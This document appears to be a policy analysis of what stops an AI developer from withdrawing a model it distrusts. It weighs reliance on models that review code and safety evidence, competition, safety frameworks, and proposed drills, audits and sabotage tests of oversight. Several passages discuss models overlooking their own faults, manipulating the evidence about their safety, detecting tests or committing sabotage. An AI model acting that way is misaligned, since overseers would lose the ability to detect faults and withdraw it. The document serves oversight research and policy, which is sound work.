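A developer may fail to discover good reasons to withdraw a model if it relies on that model to check work. At Anthropic, Claude reviews code changes and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. If Claude had a fault that affected its judgement, it might overlook the same fault in the code and sessions it was checking. Anthropic would then be relying on Claude for much of the evidence that should lead it to withdraw Claude, and could keep trusting the model without good reason.

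Even without scheming, a model that misunderstands part of the codebase when it writes a change may well misunderstand it again when it reviews the change. Two human colleagues can also share a blind spot, but this is less likely because they usually trained in different places.

The checks on the model itself raise the same concern. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 debug the infrastructure for testing it and analyse the results. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it. Its current safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also addresses the point at which AI automates research or speeds it up dramatically. Models might by then do much of the analysis behind a developer's safety claims. Anthropic recommends that developers then work to very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

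If a developer stopped using a model it distrusted to check its work, the checks would get worse. If automated review catches about a third of the bugs that cause incidents, as it did in Anthropic's retrospective analysis, removing it would let about 50% more of those bugs through. A developer that withdrew its model over a suspicion would be accepting more ordinary bugs, some in security code, to guard against a fault that might not exist.

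This reply is strong, but the figure behind it comes from a fairly easy test. The bugs were mostly human mistakes that Anthropic's engineers had missed. The result shows that Claude can catch human errors, but gives little idea of how often it catches its own, and Claude now writes most of the code it reviews. The analysis also doesn't cover flaws that a person or model had hidden on purpose. Anthropic hasn't published how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which also affects how much its staff would lose by giving it up.

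A developer that distrusted its model could keep much of the benefit of using it for code review, without relying on its honesty, by reading its objections but leaving approvals to people or another company's model. An engineer can usually confirm that a reported bug is real, whereas an approval gives the engineer nothing specific to confirm. The distrusted model would still see the code and might waste people's time with false objections, so this approach would suit a developer with doubts about its model better than one convinced that the model was hostile.

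A developer that withdrew its best model could also lose a fast way to research how to supervise such models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so they didn't have to rely on Claude's own assessment of the result. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the result was promising but not yet a solution.

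Most safety questions are harder to score. Nobody has a list of correct answers for whether a model has hidden aims, so a developer that uses related models to look for them has to trust those models' judgement. The argument still largely applies in such cases.

### Competition

A developer that stops work to deal with a safety problem falls behind its rivals. If the rivals carry on with weaker safeguards, the next frontier model will come from a less careful company. A developer that considers itself careful can therefore conclude that it should carry on, because stopping on its own would make the world less safe.

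Anthropic has itself made a large part of this argument. It wrote in June 2026 that one company could pause immediately, but this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. Another company would take the lead, and the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing still wouldn't happen. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It would also require a way to check that everyone had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

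These arguments concern pausing frontier AI development. Withdrawing one model is a much smaller step, since the developer can continue with the models it still trusts. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer that went back to last year's model kept 75% of its normal output. After 30 days, it would be about a week behind schedule, plus the time it took to switch. A complete pause would put it a month behind. A week matters in a close race, but few companies would lose their place at the frontier over it. The delay would be much longer if the developer had to withdraw the whole model family.

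The argument also assumes that the developer is safer than its rivals. A company may believe this, but the belief is harder to defend once it has serious doubts about the model that writes its code and helps train the next one. If the doubts are right, the company shares its lead with a system it doesn't control. The risk from rivals is a reason to fix or replace the model quickly rather than keep using it.

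OpenAI has promised more directly to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and it cites its pause in reinforcement learning as an example of keeping that promise. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports a similar view from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who said that OpenAI and its rivals may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that advanced systems are safe. By that standard, doubt about a model's safety may be reason enough to slow down, whereas the argument from cost rests on the assumption that managers will keep a model until someone shows it is dangerous.

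Some people doubt that companies mean what they say about slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes New York State Assembly member Alex Bores as saying that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

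A better test of these statements is whether the companies have written them into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. On this point, Anthropic's framework has become less strict. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It has also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

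Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This helps managers who already want to pause, since nobody can tell them that the policy forbids it, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to make them pause. The old commitment was also limited, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time and has done so. The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year.

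OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still contains something close to a requirement to pause development. It tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical capabilities. According to OpenAI, a system that reaches the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Fortune (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level. OpenAI's wording is a little looser, because the company could continue if it already had sufficient safeguards. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. AiNews reports that a clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals, as long as they remain more protective than the industry norm.

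| Statement or framework | When it applies | What the company undertakes | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Required protections aren't ready for the next capability level | Pause development and deployment | Anthropic could revise the policy |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Models reach listed levels of capability or use | Carry out its own plans and publish reports on the risks | It can't commit alone to the stricter industry-wide measures |
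| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Models reach High or Critical capability | Have sufficient safeguards before release or during development | Leadership decides, and rivals' conduct can change the safeguards |
| OpenAI's statement, September 2026 | Proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk | Respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping | OpenAI judges what is unacceptable |

OpenAI followed its framework when it restricted Astra, so a voluntary commitment can evidently change what a company does, even when competitors are close behind. But a developer could come to distrust a model's aims even if the model had not reached a new level of ability in any area that OpenAI tracks.

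Anthropic's current policy comes closer to that situation. It has a category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage, which Anthropic expects to apply first to models that AI companies use extensively for their own work. Such models may have a chance to influence their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A developer that distrusted its model could hardly make that argument. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in public reports. Readers could learn from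 these that Anthropic had begun to doubt Claude, but the company would still decide whether to stop using it.

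## Measures that would show whether a developer could stop

A developer that doubts its model will find it easier to stop using the model if it already knows what it would lose by stopping. It could learn most of this in advance from five measures, and two papers supply parts of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations in which staff explain work they have approved.

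Neither paper is mainly about withdrawal. In the table, "derived" marks a measure, or part of one, that follows from the formula for withdrawal cost rather than from either paper.

| Measure | What the developer records | Origin | Published now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal drill | Output lost, time to recover, and tasks nobody could do | Derived | No known results |
| Same tasks with the fallback | Success, time taken and human help on identical tasks | Chan and colleagues for people with and without AI; derived for the fallback model | Only METR's pilot, on one task |
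| Unread or unexplained changes | Share of merged changes that nobody read, and share that nobody can explain | Bodkin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues | No |
| Checks by the suspect model | Share of work that nothing else has checked | Derived, using parts of Chan and colleagues | No known figures |
| Records of a model's work | Share of its code and data that staff can find, and the time needed to replace it | Derived; Chan and colleagues discuss the tracking | No known figures |

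### Withdrawal drills

In a withdrawal drill, a developer switches a model off for some of its staff while they do their real work. Someone outside the team first writes down the week's planned tasks and what counts as finishing each one. The developer then blocks the model everywhere the team uses it, including automated code review and agents that run overnight. It logs every request for an exception, because these show which jobs people thought couldn't wait. It also follows the team for a few weeks afterwards, since postponed work and missed bugs turn up late.

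Suppose a team that normally finishes 100 planned tasks a week completes 82 when it loses its newest model and uses the previous one, and 35 in another week with similar tasks and no AI at all. The company would lose 18% of the team's output if it distrusted only its newest model, and 65% if it distrusted every model it could use. If the possible harm were the same in both cases, the probability of danger needed to justify withdrawing every model would be about 3.6 times as high (65 ÷ 18) as the probability needed to justify withdrawing only the newest.

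Knowing that AI writes 80% of a company's code would reveal neither loss. Bodkin and colleagues cite an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave that figure for his company, and Anthropic's figure is close to it. Two companies with that share could get very different drill results, say 82 and 35 tasks at one and 50 and 10 at the other. The share measures how much of the code AI writes while the model is running. The drill results also depend on how good the older model is, how much skill the staff have kept, and whether their tools work with anything else.

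The 82 completed tasks should be compared with the number the team normally finishes, because teams often plan more than they finish. If this team normally completed 90 of its 100 planned tasks, the losses would be 9% and 61%. The developer should therefore run the drill with randomly chosen teams and compare them with similar teams that keep the model.

The drill also needs more than one team. If a team had 100 tasks a week, each with an independent 82% chance of completion, it would usually complete between about 74 and 90, so a real loss of output in a single drill would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad week. Ten such teams would narrow the range to about 80% to 84%. Real tasks depend on each other, so the result would be less certain than these ranges suggest.

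A week is also short, and the same total of 82 could come from a team that was recovering or from one that was running out of work it could do.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Week | Four weeks, if Friday's pace continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering team | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 82 | 382 of 400 |
| Declining team | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 82 | 277 of 400 |

The recovering team spent Monday adapting instructions and tools written for the newer model. It won't have to repeat that work, so its loss was 18% for the week but would be under 5% for the month. The declining team did the easy tasks first and used up code that the newest model had already prepared. Its loss over four weeks would be about 31%.

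A week-long drill understates other difficulties for both teams. Nobody has to recheck the model's old work, because the company still trusts it, and little of the code the model wrote will need major changes within five days. Staff also know the model is coming back. A few teams should therefore do a longer drill, perhaps lasting a month, without knowing the end date.

A small loss that shrinks during the drill would be reassuring, provided the unfinished tasks could wait. The average loss would matter much less if those tasks included repairing a security flaw or restarting a failed training run. A loss that grew from one drill to the next would be an early warning, even if each result looked acceptable.

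A company that wanted a good result could pick a quiet week, pad the plan with easy tasks, or let staff queue up work for the model the night before. Colleagues on other teams who still had access to the model could also quietly do the hard parts. An outside evaluator could prevent most of this by choosing the teams and dates and reading the access logs.

The closest published figures are OpenAI's, which show how computing moved to other models after the company restricted Astra. A drill would also record how much work was finished, which is harder to measure but is what the company would lose.

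### The same tasks with the fallback

A developer can also compare models on old tasks without interrupting anyone's current work. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how well people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI do the same research tasks. To estimate what it would lose by giving up its current model, the developer would add groups that work with last year's model or a competitor's. METR's pilot compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 in this way, but on only one task.

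The developer would take a random sample of recent internal tasks, restore the codebase to its state before each one, and have different people do the task with different models. It would record whether they succeeded, how long they took, and how often a person had to step in. Models could do many of the tasks without people, so the developer could repeat that part cheaply whenever it had a new model.

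The choice of tasks can make a new model look better than an old one when the two are equally capable. Suppose each model succeeds on a random 60% of attempts. If the company tests the old model only on tasks the new model has already completed, and doesn't rerun the new model, it will compare a recorded success rate of 100% with 60% for the old one. A fair test would include tasks the new model failed and give both models a fresh attempt at every task. The company would also have to check that neither model had trained on the finished solutions, which is a real possibility if it trains models on its own codebase.

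The result would be reassuring if the fallback finished nearly as many tasks with a little more help, but worrying if it failed at every task of some essential kind, such as diagnosing crashed training runs. Results by type of task are therefore more useful than one overall score.

A developer could make its older fallback model look better by choosing simple tasks or spending weeks tuning that model's tools. The developer also has a reason to make that model look worse, since a large improvement over last year's model helps sell the new one. Both models should get the same preparation time.

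OpenAI already publishes how often its agents complete tasks of different lengths. If it also ran those tasks with an older model, comparing the success rates would provide evidence of how withdrawing the newer model would affect its work.

### Changes that nobody has read or can explain

If a company withdraws a model, somebody still has to maintain the code the model wrote. The company should know how much of that code people have read and how much they could explain. It can estimate the first from review records, although a person can open a change and approve it within seconds. To learn the second, it has to ask people.

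The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose resemble a thesis defence. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or a large change to a system, and study it before they tell the team. At short notice, the people responsible then attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes and explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

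Different people can answer for different parts, as long as somebody understands each important part. They need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that. A failed audit would stop the release, including internal release, of anything that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

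The number of audits needed follows from simple probability. If a fraction *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance of finding one. A clean result doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 13% of the work would fail, 22 random audits would still all pass about 5% of the time. Auditors could find problems sooner by concentrating on risky work, but they would also need some random audits to estimate how much of the company's work would fail overall.

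Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. No developer has tried it yet, and the grading rules are untested.

Staff might cram before the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors can ask what people knew when they approved the work and check the answers against records from that time. Cramming matters less when auditors are judging whether a company could withdraw a model than when they are judging past oversight, because an engineer who can learn a system in two days could probably also maintain it after the model had gone. But the engineer would have to study it without AI, and the company would need people to learn many systems at once. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months reasonable for a team to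 regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. Withdrawing a model that had worked on every system would have a similar effect on every team at the same time.

They report that no frontier developer publishes a measure of how well its staff understand agents' work. Remarks by individuals are not encouraging. For example, they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

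The paper also has figures from public AI projects run by 224 organisations. In the second quarter of 2026, human reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%, even though people still formally reviewed about 80% of them, the same as before agents arrived. A company that reported only its review rate would not reveal the decline in comments.

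Among accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the share reviewed by a person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of the fall came from changes in which projects were active, since the median in a fixed set of projects was 40%. Frontier developers may review code more carefully than public projects do, but they produce enough of it that they should measure the share that people review.

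### Checks by the model under suspicion

A developer also needs to know which safety checks it would lose if it stopped using the model. For every code review, safety test and monitoring alert, it would record which model did the checking and whether a person or an unrelated model also checked the same work.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a week and its newest model reviews 900 of them. A person or another model also reviews 250 of those 900. The newest model is the only reviewer of the other 650, or 65% of all the changes merged. If the previous model in the same family did 150 of the 250 additional reviews, and the company distrusted that model too, the share of changes reviewed only by distrusted models would be 80%.

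A low share would be reassuring only if the independent checks worked. Chan and colleagues propose testing a company's oversight by instructing a model to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of its systems and counting how many attempts the oversight catches. The company could run this test twice, once with all its checks and once without those done by the model it might have to withdraw. If it caught 40 of 50 attempts the first time and 30 the second, it would know that withdrawal would cost it a quarter of its detections. (The test doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.)

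A developer could most easily game the share by counting a person's click on "approve" as an independent check. The sabotage test would expose this if the reviewers didn't know which changes contained planted faults.

Managers may also depend on the model for their biggest decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff after decisions such as whether to launch a training run, to ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the recommendation. The company should ask the same questions about a decision to keep or withdraw a model. If the suspect model had written most of the analysis, managers would want someone else to redo it before they decided.

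In September, Anthropic published measurements of how well it can oversee and intervene in what its agents do. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have, so they can monitor such measurements. Those evaluators could ask for the measurements to be broken down by which model does the checking.

### Finding and replacing what a model wrote

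A developer needs records of each model's work, much as food manufacturers keep batch records so that they can recall a contaminated product. The record for a piece of code would include the model's exact version, the session that produced the code, the person responsible and any later edits. The record for training data would also list every model trained on it. Companies could get much of this information from the methods they use to credit lines of code to AI, if those methods distinguished between models and the companies kept the results.

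Chan and colleagues note that companies may need to build systems to track which parts of a mixed output came from AI, and they cite a labelling standard proposed by the coding company Cursor. The main question in a withdrawal is how much the records miss. A company could estimate this by searching for the model's work in two separate ways. Suppose commit labels identify 8,000 changes by the model, matching against its saved sessions identifies 9,000, and 7,500 appear in both lists. If the two methods miss changes independently, the total is about

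8,000 × 9,000 ÷ 7,500 = 9,600

The two lists together contain 9,500 different changes, so about 100 are missing. The number missing would be higher if both methods tended to miss the same changes, such as those engineers copied by hand from a chat window.

The company would then have people or an unrelated model replace a random sample of the changes, and record how long this took. It would be a good result if the team found nearly all the security code the model had written within a day and could replace it within weeks. A company would be in a much worse position if it could find the code but couldn't identify which later models had been trained on the model's output.

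A company could make itself look better at finding agent-written code by testing only recent, clearly labelled code. An outside evaluator could make this harder by having agents contribute a few hundred changes by various routes, then asking a team that hasn't been told about those changes to find everything the agents wrote.

### Proposals to track automation

Most existing proposals measure how much of AI research is done by AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories and more than 60 tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. O\*NET's descriptions are too broad to be much use here, whereas Epoch AI's tasks are as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they arise.

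The scale rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI leads the task under a person's supervision. Anthropic reported this level for about a quarter of its research and development. OpenAI used the six categories in its September report.

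Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and asks for better ways to produce them. The ratings also apply to work done with the model in use. To estimate the effect of withdrawing the model, a developer could rate each task twice, once with its newest model and once with the fallback. A task that fell from 4 to 3 would need more human attention, while one that fell from 4 to 1 would need a person who could still do it.

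Six of the 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues bear fairly directly on withdrawal. The feasibility and sensitivity ratings are also theirs. Sensitivity means how reluctant a company would be to share the results.

| Metric | Use in judging withdrawal | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of people, AI and mixed teams | Estimates the loss if staff have to work alone | Moderate | Low to moderate |
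| Tests of oversight with deliberate sabotage | Shows which checks would still work | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Identifies decisions that someone may have to revisit | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Shows how much practice people still get | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Helps decide which old work to recheck first | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
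| List of actions AI may take, with the approval required | Identifies jobs that would need a new owner | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The list of permitted actions is probably the best place to start, since companies must already decide what their agents may do. But Chan and colleagues warn that practice can differ from the written rules, that many of their metrics would reveal automation only after it had happened, and that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A mandatory drill could create a similar incentive to understate the loss.

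OpenAI wants the law to require companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It says it will keep publishing this information even without such a law, as far as security and commercial secrecy allow. The requirement would be useful, but tracking progress doesn't show how hard it would be for a company to stop, so the law should also require companies to report drill results.

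### What the law asks about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers internal use directly. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large frontier developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company could presumably meet both requirements by describing its monitoring, without saying how the company would operate if it had to switch the model off.

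New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bodkin and colleagues. As amended, it closely follows the California law, so its requirements on internal use are probably similar.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to develop or use a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, their options include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The code therefore assumes that a company can stop.

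None of the three appears to require evidence that a developer could stop using its own models for internal work. Regulators could close much of this gap by adding a few questions to the reports that companies already write. They could ask when the company last worked without its main model, what it used instead, how much output it lost and which tasks it couldn't do.

### Cost, secrecy and misleading numbers

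Drills would cost most companies little work, although they would slow down companies that are racing each other. Suppose a developer with 1,000 technical staff has 100 of them spend one week with the previous model and another week with no AI. At the loss rates in the earlier example, it would lose 18 + 65 = 83 person-weeks. If each person works 48 weeks a year, that is about 0.17% of the annual total. Planning and measurement would add to the loss, but staff would get some practice, and the company would find out which of its tools work only with the newest model.

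The objection is stronger for teams that keep live systems running. A company shouldn't leave its security monitoring broken for a week to find out that nobody can repair it without the model. Those teams could practise on a copy of the system while the model stays available for the live one.

Companies also have reasons to keep the results secret. Publishing a drill result that showed a 50% loss without an unreleased model would reveal to competitors how good that model was, and might help an attacker decide what to disable. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed for similar reasons, METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. A company could similarly give the details of a drill to an outside evaluator and publish a broad range, such as "10% to 25%".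 Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the most sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, possibly with industry-wide totals made public.

Companies can also become more open when they see a reason to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI had published its own record a month earlier. Kaplan says AI companies rarely share such data. The percentage of tasks a team finished with an older model would probably be less useful to a competitor than these records.

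The objection that the reported losses could be misleading is harder to answer. A company that needed to report a small loss might keep an older model running and choose easy drills, while its staff forgot how to do the difficult work. A small loss could also mean only that the new model wasn't much better than the old one. And a drill can't show whether the fallback model can be trusted, because the company decides beforehand which model to use. In a real crisis, investigators might find the same fault in both models.

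Bodkin and colleagues describe a related problem with thresholds, citing a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one thought that the more concrete a red line for automated research became, the less it had to do with the danger behind it. A rule that a company must lose no more than 20% of its output would have this problem, because the limit would be arbitrary and managers would aim for it.

The developer can deal with some of this by reporting several results together. Drills with the previous model, with a competitor's model and with no AI test readiness for different faults, so a company that did well in only the first couldn't claim to be ready for a fault in its whole model family. The developer should also publish the list of unfinished tasks, or at least give it to evaluators, because a percentage can hide one task that matters more than all the others. Before each drill, managers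 could write down the loss they expect. If they expected 10% and the result was 40%, they would learn that they had misjudged their dependence, whatever the right limit might be.
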